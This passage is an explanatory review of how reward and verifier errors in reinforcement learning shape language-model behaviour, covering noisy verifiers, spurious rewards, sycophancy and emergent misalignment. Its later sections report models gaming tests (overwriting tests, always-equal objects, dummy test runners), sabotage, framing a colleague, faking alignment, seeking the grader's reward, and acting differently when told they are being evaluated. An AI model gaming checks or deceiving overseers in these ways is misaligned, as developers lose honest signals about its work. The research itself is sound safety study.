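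Inverting the rewards for a whole group of responses reverses the training update from that group. If a fraction f of groups is inverted, the average update is 1 − 2f times the clean one, or 60% of it at f = 0.2. Inverting the rewards for individual responses appears to do more harm. At a 10% inversion rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual inversions and 0.891 with whole-group inversions, although the researchers ran only two seeds with individual inversions.

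GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards is a likely reason. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, inverting every mark leaves their rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Inverting only one mark gives that response an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4 each, which teaches the model to avoid a right answer.

Many real verifiers look safe by the standard of J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites error rates on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.50.

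These rates may change, however, because the verifier faces different answers as the model improves. One verifier that worked without an answer key caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the models it judged became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. At 17%, its J is at most 0.17, even if it accepts every right answer.

### Mistakes that depend on the answer

The theory assumes that a verifier's mistakes do not depend on what the answer looks like, but real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such mistakes by rewriting a known right answer without changing its meaning, so that any rejection is an error. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites.

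A checker that repeats the same mistake can mislead training even when J is well above zero. Suppose a model writes the right program 10% of the time, one particular wrong program 60% of the time and other wrong programs 30% of the time. The tests accept only the right program and the common wrong one, which makes up two thirds of the wrong answers. J is therefore 0.33, and the theory of random mistakes predicts that training will succeed. But both accepted programs always score 1, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, too, the more common of two equally rewarded answers tends to become dominant, and here that is the wrong program.

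In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier mistakes with *systematic* ones, which depend on some property of the response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false negatives, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English.

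Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every response earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stalled. In other experiments, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

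The two words had different effects because they tended to appear in different kinds of responses. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to reason correctly, while those with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented output.

Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded during training and did no harm, much like the benign errors on improbable outputs that Shang and colleagues describe.

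A verifier's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and made it accept only those above or only those below. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

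Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The experiments used a simple task and artificial errors, so they show that systematic errors can cause these failures, but not how often real errors do.

Some real verifiers have caused similar collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that accepted generic opening phrases. 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment with a language-model judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The same verifier can therefore ruin some runs and not others, depending on whether the policy learns to exploit its weakness.

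### A preregistered test of leaky test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined the false positives of a test suite that developers use. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and wrong programs sometimes pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and only the added tests in the other. Both sets used the same problems, the same five seeds and otherwise identical settings. Zhang fixed the main predictions and criteria before collecting the data.

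The effect on average ability was small. On 292 new problems, always scored with the added tests, the model trained on the stricter reward finished 0.20 points ahead. The 90% interval was −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. But the looser tests made the model look better during training because they gave 8.37 points more reward than the stricter ones.

Those averages hid many buggy programs that had earned reward. Before training, Zhang had drawn 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This audit took little compute and flagged 77 of the 250 problems as leaky. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged problems failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Across problems, the rank correlation between the audit's score and the share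 of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the added tests. About 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 60%. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the added tests.

In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the added tests. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 verified wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one exploit. Untrained models already made the same kinds of errors. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

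Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed the same concentration of false positives on leaky problems. Zhang also trained these two for 800 steps and found no growth, although the Llama runs could easily have missed a modest rise. The leaky reward's effect on new leaky problems is less clear, because the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse on them with that reward but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so the results are weak evidence about capable agents, which have many more ways to exploit a test suite.

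### Why studies of noise disagree

Researchers disagree about whether training tolerates a lot of noise in the rewards or is badly damaged by it, but Gupta and Joshi find that much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of error is specified. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with inverted rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In another, researchers replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such a key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the errors do not average out.

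Training settings explain some of the remaining differences. One study found that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed amount of training, a KL penalty and no *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. The theory predicts lower final accuracy under a KL penalty, and restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

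The threshold also explains why a model learned nothing when 50% of marks were flipped, since J is then zero. It does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. It also does not explain the result of training with answer keys that were all wrong. A verifier that uses such keys never accepts a right answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one, so J is negative. The theory therefore predicts collapse, but accuracy ended only 9.8 points below that of clean training.

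### When random or wrong rewards improve a model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards with no connection to correctness could raise accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 with rewards for matching a wrong answer, and 21.4 with rewards decided by a coin toss. The wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

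The researchers attribute much of the gain to a habit the Qwen model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Coin-toss rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

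A reward for matching a wrong answer can carry useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response had to state a readable final answer to match any of them. A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information, so the updates it produces should average to zero. They attribute its observed effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, for example, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, coin-toss rewards had no consistent benefit, and individual runs improved or declined by chance.

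Other researchers suspect that the benchmark was in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the gains from random rewards on the Qwen model but not on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the paper, an unsuitable prompt format probably made the Qwen model's starting accuracy look too low. Shao and colleagues found that the weak and wrong rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff.

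Memorised answers may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping under random rewards makes outputs more predictable, but that this is not enough to improve accuracy. They propose a model in which random rewards can help even on uncontaminated benchmarks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an OLMo-2 model trained for 500 steps with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that an instruction can draw out abilities the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce.

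In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested several surprising claims across models and tasks, including the claim that rewards need not be very accurate. They measured what a model can already do by its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a pass@16 of about 81%. Many of the surprising results appeared only where the starting model already had a high pass@k. On other tasks, the methods behind those results produced little learning, while standard reinforcement learning still worked.

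A rise in accuracy during training is weak evidence that the verifier is sound, particularly if the model could already do the task. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing this rise with the one produced by random rewards, using more than one model family and benchmarks newer than the models. They also recommend measuring how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the model's own responses from the start and end of training, since a verifier that is accurate on the first responses may be much less accurate on the last.

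## Can a small reward error change behaviour where it was never rewarded?

When a verifier accepts a wrong answer to a problem, training makes the model more likely to give that answer. An error in the reward can also change the model's answers to other prompts, including prompts for which the reward is correct. This effect does not appear in the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, where the probability of a response depends only on the reference policy and the rewards for the same prompt. If a reward overrates jokes in answers to children, the optimal policy tells children more jokes but answers adults as it would have without the error.

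The formula treats the policy as a table with a separate row for each prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that changes its answer to one prompt usually changes its answers to others.

A model with only two parameters, a and b, can change its behaviour where it was never rewarded. Suppose the log-odds of using a certain word are a for ordinary prompts and a + b for prompts that ask for a playful style, and training rewards the word only in playful answers. Each gradient step raises a and b by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the playful log-odds. When the word's odds have grown ninefold in playful answers, they have grown threefold in ordinary ones. Raising b alone would earn the same reward and leave ordinary answers unchanged, but the steepest path to a higher reward changes both parameters.

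Ordinary prompts can stop the word from spreading if their reward penalises it, since training then lowers a and raises b further. If their reward doesn't depend on the word, it does nothing to reduce the word's use. A KL penalty may not help either. Training programs usually estimate it from responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't limit changes in answers to other kinds of prompt.

### The goblin habit

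The best-documented case in a deployed product was harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

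ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" option came with instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. When creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality. The remaining third came from responses without the Nerdy personality.

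The instructions explained part of the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, but the reward had strengthened it. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Training used this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. Yet creature words became more common both with and without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds. In the two-parameter example, this would happen if training had changed mainly the parameter a, which affects every prompt.

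The habit could then also spread through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. OpenAI reuses some model outputs as examples for this training, so a word that one model overuses can enter the training data of the next. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a similar effect in experiments, where a "student" model cheated more often after researchers fine-tuned it on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat.

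OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent.

The reward error was small in scope, since it affected only prompts that used one personality. It may also have been small in size, acting mostly as a tie-breaker between otherwise equal answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many points a creature word added. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets where the reward favoured creatures and doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. The evidence for transfer is the parallel growth with and without the Nerdy prompt. This is good evidence, but a comparison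 between two training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward would be stronger, and OpenAI doesn't describe one.

### The GPT-4o update

The overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a different cause. OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

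OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who trialled it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update and withdrew it a few days later.

This case shows that adding one imperfect component to a reward can change the balance among the others. It does not show an error spreading to unrewarded situations, because the reward favoured the unwanted behaviour directly. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the components, so outsiders can't tell whether the combined reward changed only slightly. The preference for agreeable answers was probably small in any single rating, but it was systematic and applied to conversations on every subject.

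### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

A response has many properties that its reward ignores, such as its tone or its wording. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how such a property, or *trait*, changes during training. Let s be a number that measures the trait in a response, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. If the trait depends only on the text, its average level changes by

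change in average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Biologists know this as the *Price equation*, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. A trait that brings no advantage can still spread because it tends to occur with something that does.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and hedging words appear in 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, or 20% of answers overall. A training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. Hedging words then appear in 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 22% of answers, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

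Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person. They varied how often this hint was right during training, from 10% to 90%, with three random seeds for each setting, and rewarded only correct answers. Afterwards, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how often changing the hint changed its answer.

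Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The reward was accurate, since every right answer earned it and no wrong answer did. But the example questions have four options, so a hint that is right half the time is much better than guessing, and following it is easier than doing the arithmetic. An accurate reward can therefore produce bad behaviour if a shortcut works during training but stops working later.

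The Price equation closely tracked the changes in the experiment, but it is an exact accounting identity and not a forecast. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of responses, its log-odds grow at a rate of about

2c · g · p(1 − p),

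where c is a constant for the training recipe and g is the behaviour's reward advantage. The advantage is the average gap between responses with and without the behaviour, measured in standard deviations of the reward within each group of responses.

For the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour grow about 250 times as fast when it appears in half of all responses as when it appears in one in 1,000. A behaviour takes about nine times as long to grow from 0.1% to 50% of responses as from 1% to 50%. A tiny bonus can still produce a large g, as in the earlier example of a format bonus under GRPO. The report found that frequency and advantage together predicted changes more accurately than frequency alone. However, the equation describes only how a behaviour grows where the reward favours it, not how it spreads to other kinds of prompt.

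### From rewarded mistakes to general misbehaviour

Goblins and misplaced trust in hints are narrow habits. Researchers are more concerned about *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trace the idea to 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved. They trained the models on example responses, without any reward.

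*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on narrow datasets with two graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers led to significant misalignment in many domains, more so in models trained only to be helpful than in models that had also had safety training. The paper argues that a reward carries much less information than a full example response, so a generally bad character must be easy to train into a model, perhaps because the model already represents one.

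The reward error in this experiment was as large as it could be, because the grader reversed the intended ranking of right and wrong answers throughout the training data. The result shows how far the effects of an error can spread, but not that a small error is enough to cause that spread.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer an explanation for why misbehaviour spreads beyond the training task. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only on that task, but this required an added KL penalty. The general solution, in which the model misbehaves more widely, fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances. In the two-parameter example, the general solution raises a and the narrow one raises only b. A penalty on changes to the model's answers to ordinary prompts can favour the narrow solution.

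### Cheating on programming tasks

A more realistic source of error is a flaw in a training environment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in the company's real reinforcement learning environments for programming. They told the models about the cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or by training them on synthetic documents describing the cheats. The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all evaluations.

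Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect those environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. A program could earn full marks without solving the problem by ending the test run early with a code that signals success, by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or by altering the test report.

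When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. In the runs with the most misalignment, the average misalignment rate across the tests was only 4.0–6.4%. When the models instead learned about the cheats from about 70,000 synthetic documents, only the Olmo models began to cheat, and their misalignment rates were 5.7–12.8%.

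The rates behind these averages varied widely between tests. The model from the run with the 12.8% rate misbehaved in 65% of cases in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, and in at most 5.5% of cases in the other tests reported. Framing a colleague therefore accounted for about five-sixths of that run's score. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more often than a model trained in the same way with the cheats disabled. The evidence was weaker for the smaller Olmo model because its comparison model had also become more likely to misbehave.

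Some of the misbehaviour after reinforcement learning may have come from what the models learned about cheating from the synthetic documents, not from the reward. Two of the four models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, became more misaligned after training on these documents and before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this in their model.

The reward error in these environments was small only on average and only at first. A cheating program received full marks without solving the problem, so the uniform error was at its maximum. But after reading the documents, the models almost never cheated unless the prompt encouraged them to, so the average error on their initial responses was close to zero. Training then made the mis-scored outputs common, as in the earlier example of the one-in-a-million response.

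A KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Golechha and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and most runs learned to cheat at every weight. With the highest weight, the models more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then cheated. These models also showed less misalignment in the tests. The researchers suggest that such models may have memorised the cheats without reasoning about them, but caution that they compared few runs. If the effect is real, the penalty kept the models' words closer to the reference policy than their actions. Relaxing the penalty can make the reasoning harder to read. Sullivan and Koller prove that no method can limit how far the language of a model's reasoning drifts without also limiting the reward the model can earn.

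### Cheating without wider misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov found that widespread cheating does not always lead to other misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of flawed programming environments. The models saw no documents or prompts about the cheats and discovered them during training, which had no KL penalty to keep them close to the original models.

Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. It overwrote tests, copied the expected outputs and replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over unevenly to unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test where a model can cheat against a strong opponent. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed, and they missed shortcuts that the researchers considered obvious.

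The researchers found almost no change outside tasks with a score to exploit. Both models scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, before and after training. The exception was a test of whether a model disrupts its own monitoring, which Kimi sometimes failed even before training. An automated search also found no significant differences in behaviour between the trained and untrained GPT-OSS.

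The reward errors here were large wherever a cheat worked, and they were probably more common at the start than in the UK experiments, since both models found their first cheats fairly easily. But the behaviour spread less than it did in the UK experiments. The size of a reward error is therefore a poor predictor of how far its effects will spread, even when the training tasks are broadly similar.

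### Changing the description of the cheat

Developers can also influence the spread without changing the reward. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the cheat, so the model is following its instructions when it cheats. If the cheat were prohibited, the model would be learning to disobey. If disobedience is what generalises, permission should reduce wider misalignment. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, this was one of three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, along with preventing the cheating and giving the model varied safety training.

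The remedy changes the instructions but not the score each program receives. The distances between reward functions described in earlier sections would therefore all be zero, so they could not predict a difference in how the behaviour spreads.

Attempts to reproduce the effect have been less successful. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and fastest when the prompt encouraged cheating. But the prompts that permitted cheating produced the highest misalignment in two of the tests, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The experiment had one run per prompt, and its KL weight of 0.02 may itself have reduced misalignment, so it doesn't refute the Anthropic result.

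Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse. Partway through training, they added an emphatic warning that cheating was unacceptable and a clear sign of a broken model. The models obeyed briefly, and their reward fell, but they were soon cheating as often as before. Their reasoning never mentioned the warning. After about 50 steps, the models still showed practically no misalignment in other tests. They may have learned to ignore the warning rather than defy it.

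### What may explain the disagreement

The choice of model may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Both models can therefore change in this way, although reinforcement learning may be less likely to cause the change in them than in Claude, Anthropic's model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a stronger effect in helpful-only models, which suggests that earlier safety training also matters.

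Yudelson and Ivanov find it plausible that the synthetic documents contributed. Documents that describe many kinds of cheating may teach a model to see them as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. Each reward for cheating would then also strengthen that character. A model that discovers cheats for itself may instead learn them as separate techniques. Golechha and colleagues measured an increase in misalignment before any reward training, which supports this idea, but they also found some misalignment in models that had learned about the cheats from the prompt alone.

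The variety of cheats could matter too, but researchers disagree about whether more variety increases or reduces misalignment. Golechha and colleagues used only three cheats, which a model can memorise. They expected more variety to cause more misalignment, because the model would have to learn a general tendency to exploit tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov used a greater variety and found less misalignment. They suggest that many different cheats may teach a model a set of techniques without changing its character, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's.

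The results are harder to compare because the studies measured behaviour differently. Golechha and colleagues found that the original automated judges sometimes classified confused or garbled text from small models as misaligned, so they used a stricter judge that required clear evidence of bad intent. In a small test, telling one of their misaligned models that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically did, so low misalignment scores may partly reflect a model's awareness of the test. Yudelson and Ivanov cannot rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have had a wider effect. Kimi in particular was difficult to train.

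### Learning to seek the reward itself

A reward error might also spread if the model learns to pursue whatever its grader scores highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example of how training can leave the goal ambiguous. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but both goals earned it equally well. In the same way, "solve the task" and "please the grader" earn the same reward until the grader makes a mistake.

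To tell these goals apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader. The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after training with verifiable rewards and found no such effect.

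If a model learns to seek reward, small errors in the reward become more dangerous. An ordinary policy has to exploit a rare error by chance before training can strengthen that behaviour, whereas a reward-seeking policy may look for such errors in tasks it has never seen.

Two theoretical studies suggest that varied training makes this more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. A trick that works in one environment out of 100 is reinforced in only about 1% of training, while a strategy that works in all of them is reinforced throughout. *Physics of RL* finds in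 a toy model that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it was at the start.

The models Yudelson and Ivanov trained only partly fit this prediction. They sought reward more often than before, especially where the scoring was obvious, but they did not search persistently for ways to raise their score. The researchers suspect that current models may not be capable enough to learn such a general drive from this training.

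### Predicting which behaviours will change

Even when developers know which behaviour they are training, they can't reliably predict its side effects. One research group chose 24 behavioural tendencies, fine-tuned models to show more or less of each, and measured the effect on the others. It then invited outsiders to predict part of the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured changes, or 0.28 if blank predictions counted as forecasts of no change. The highest achievable correlation was about 0.85. Predictions based on human psychology reached 0.30. All of these are better than chance, but too weak to justify testing only the behaviours that a theory picks out. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the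 side effects of a reward error may follow a different pattern.
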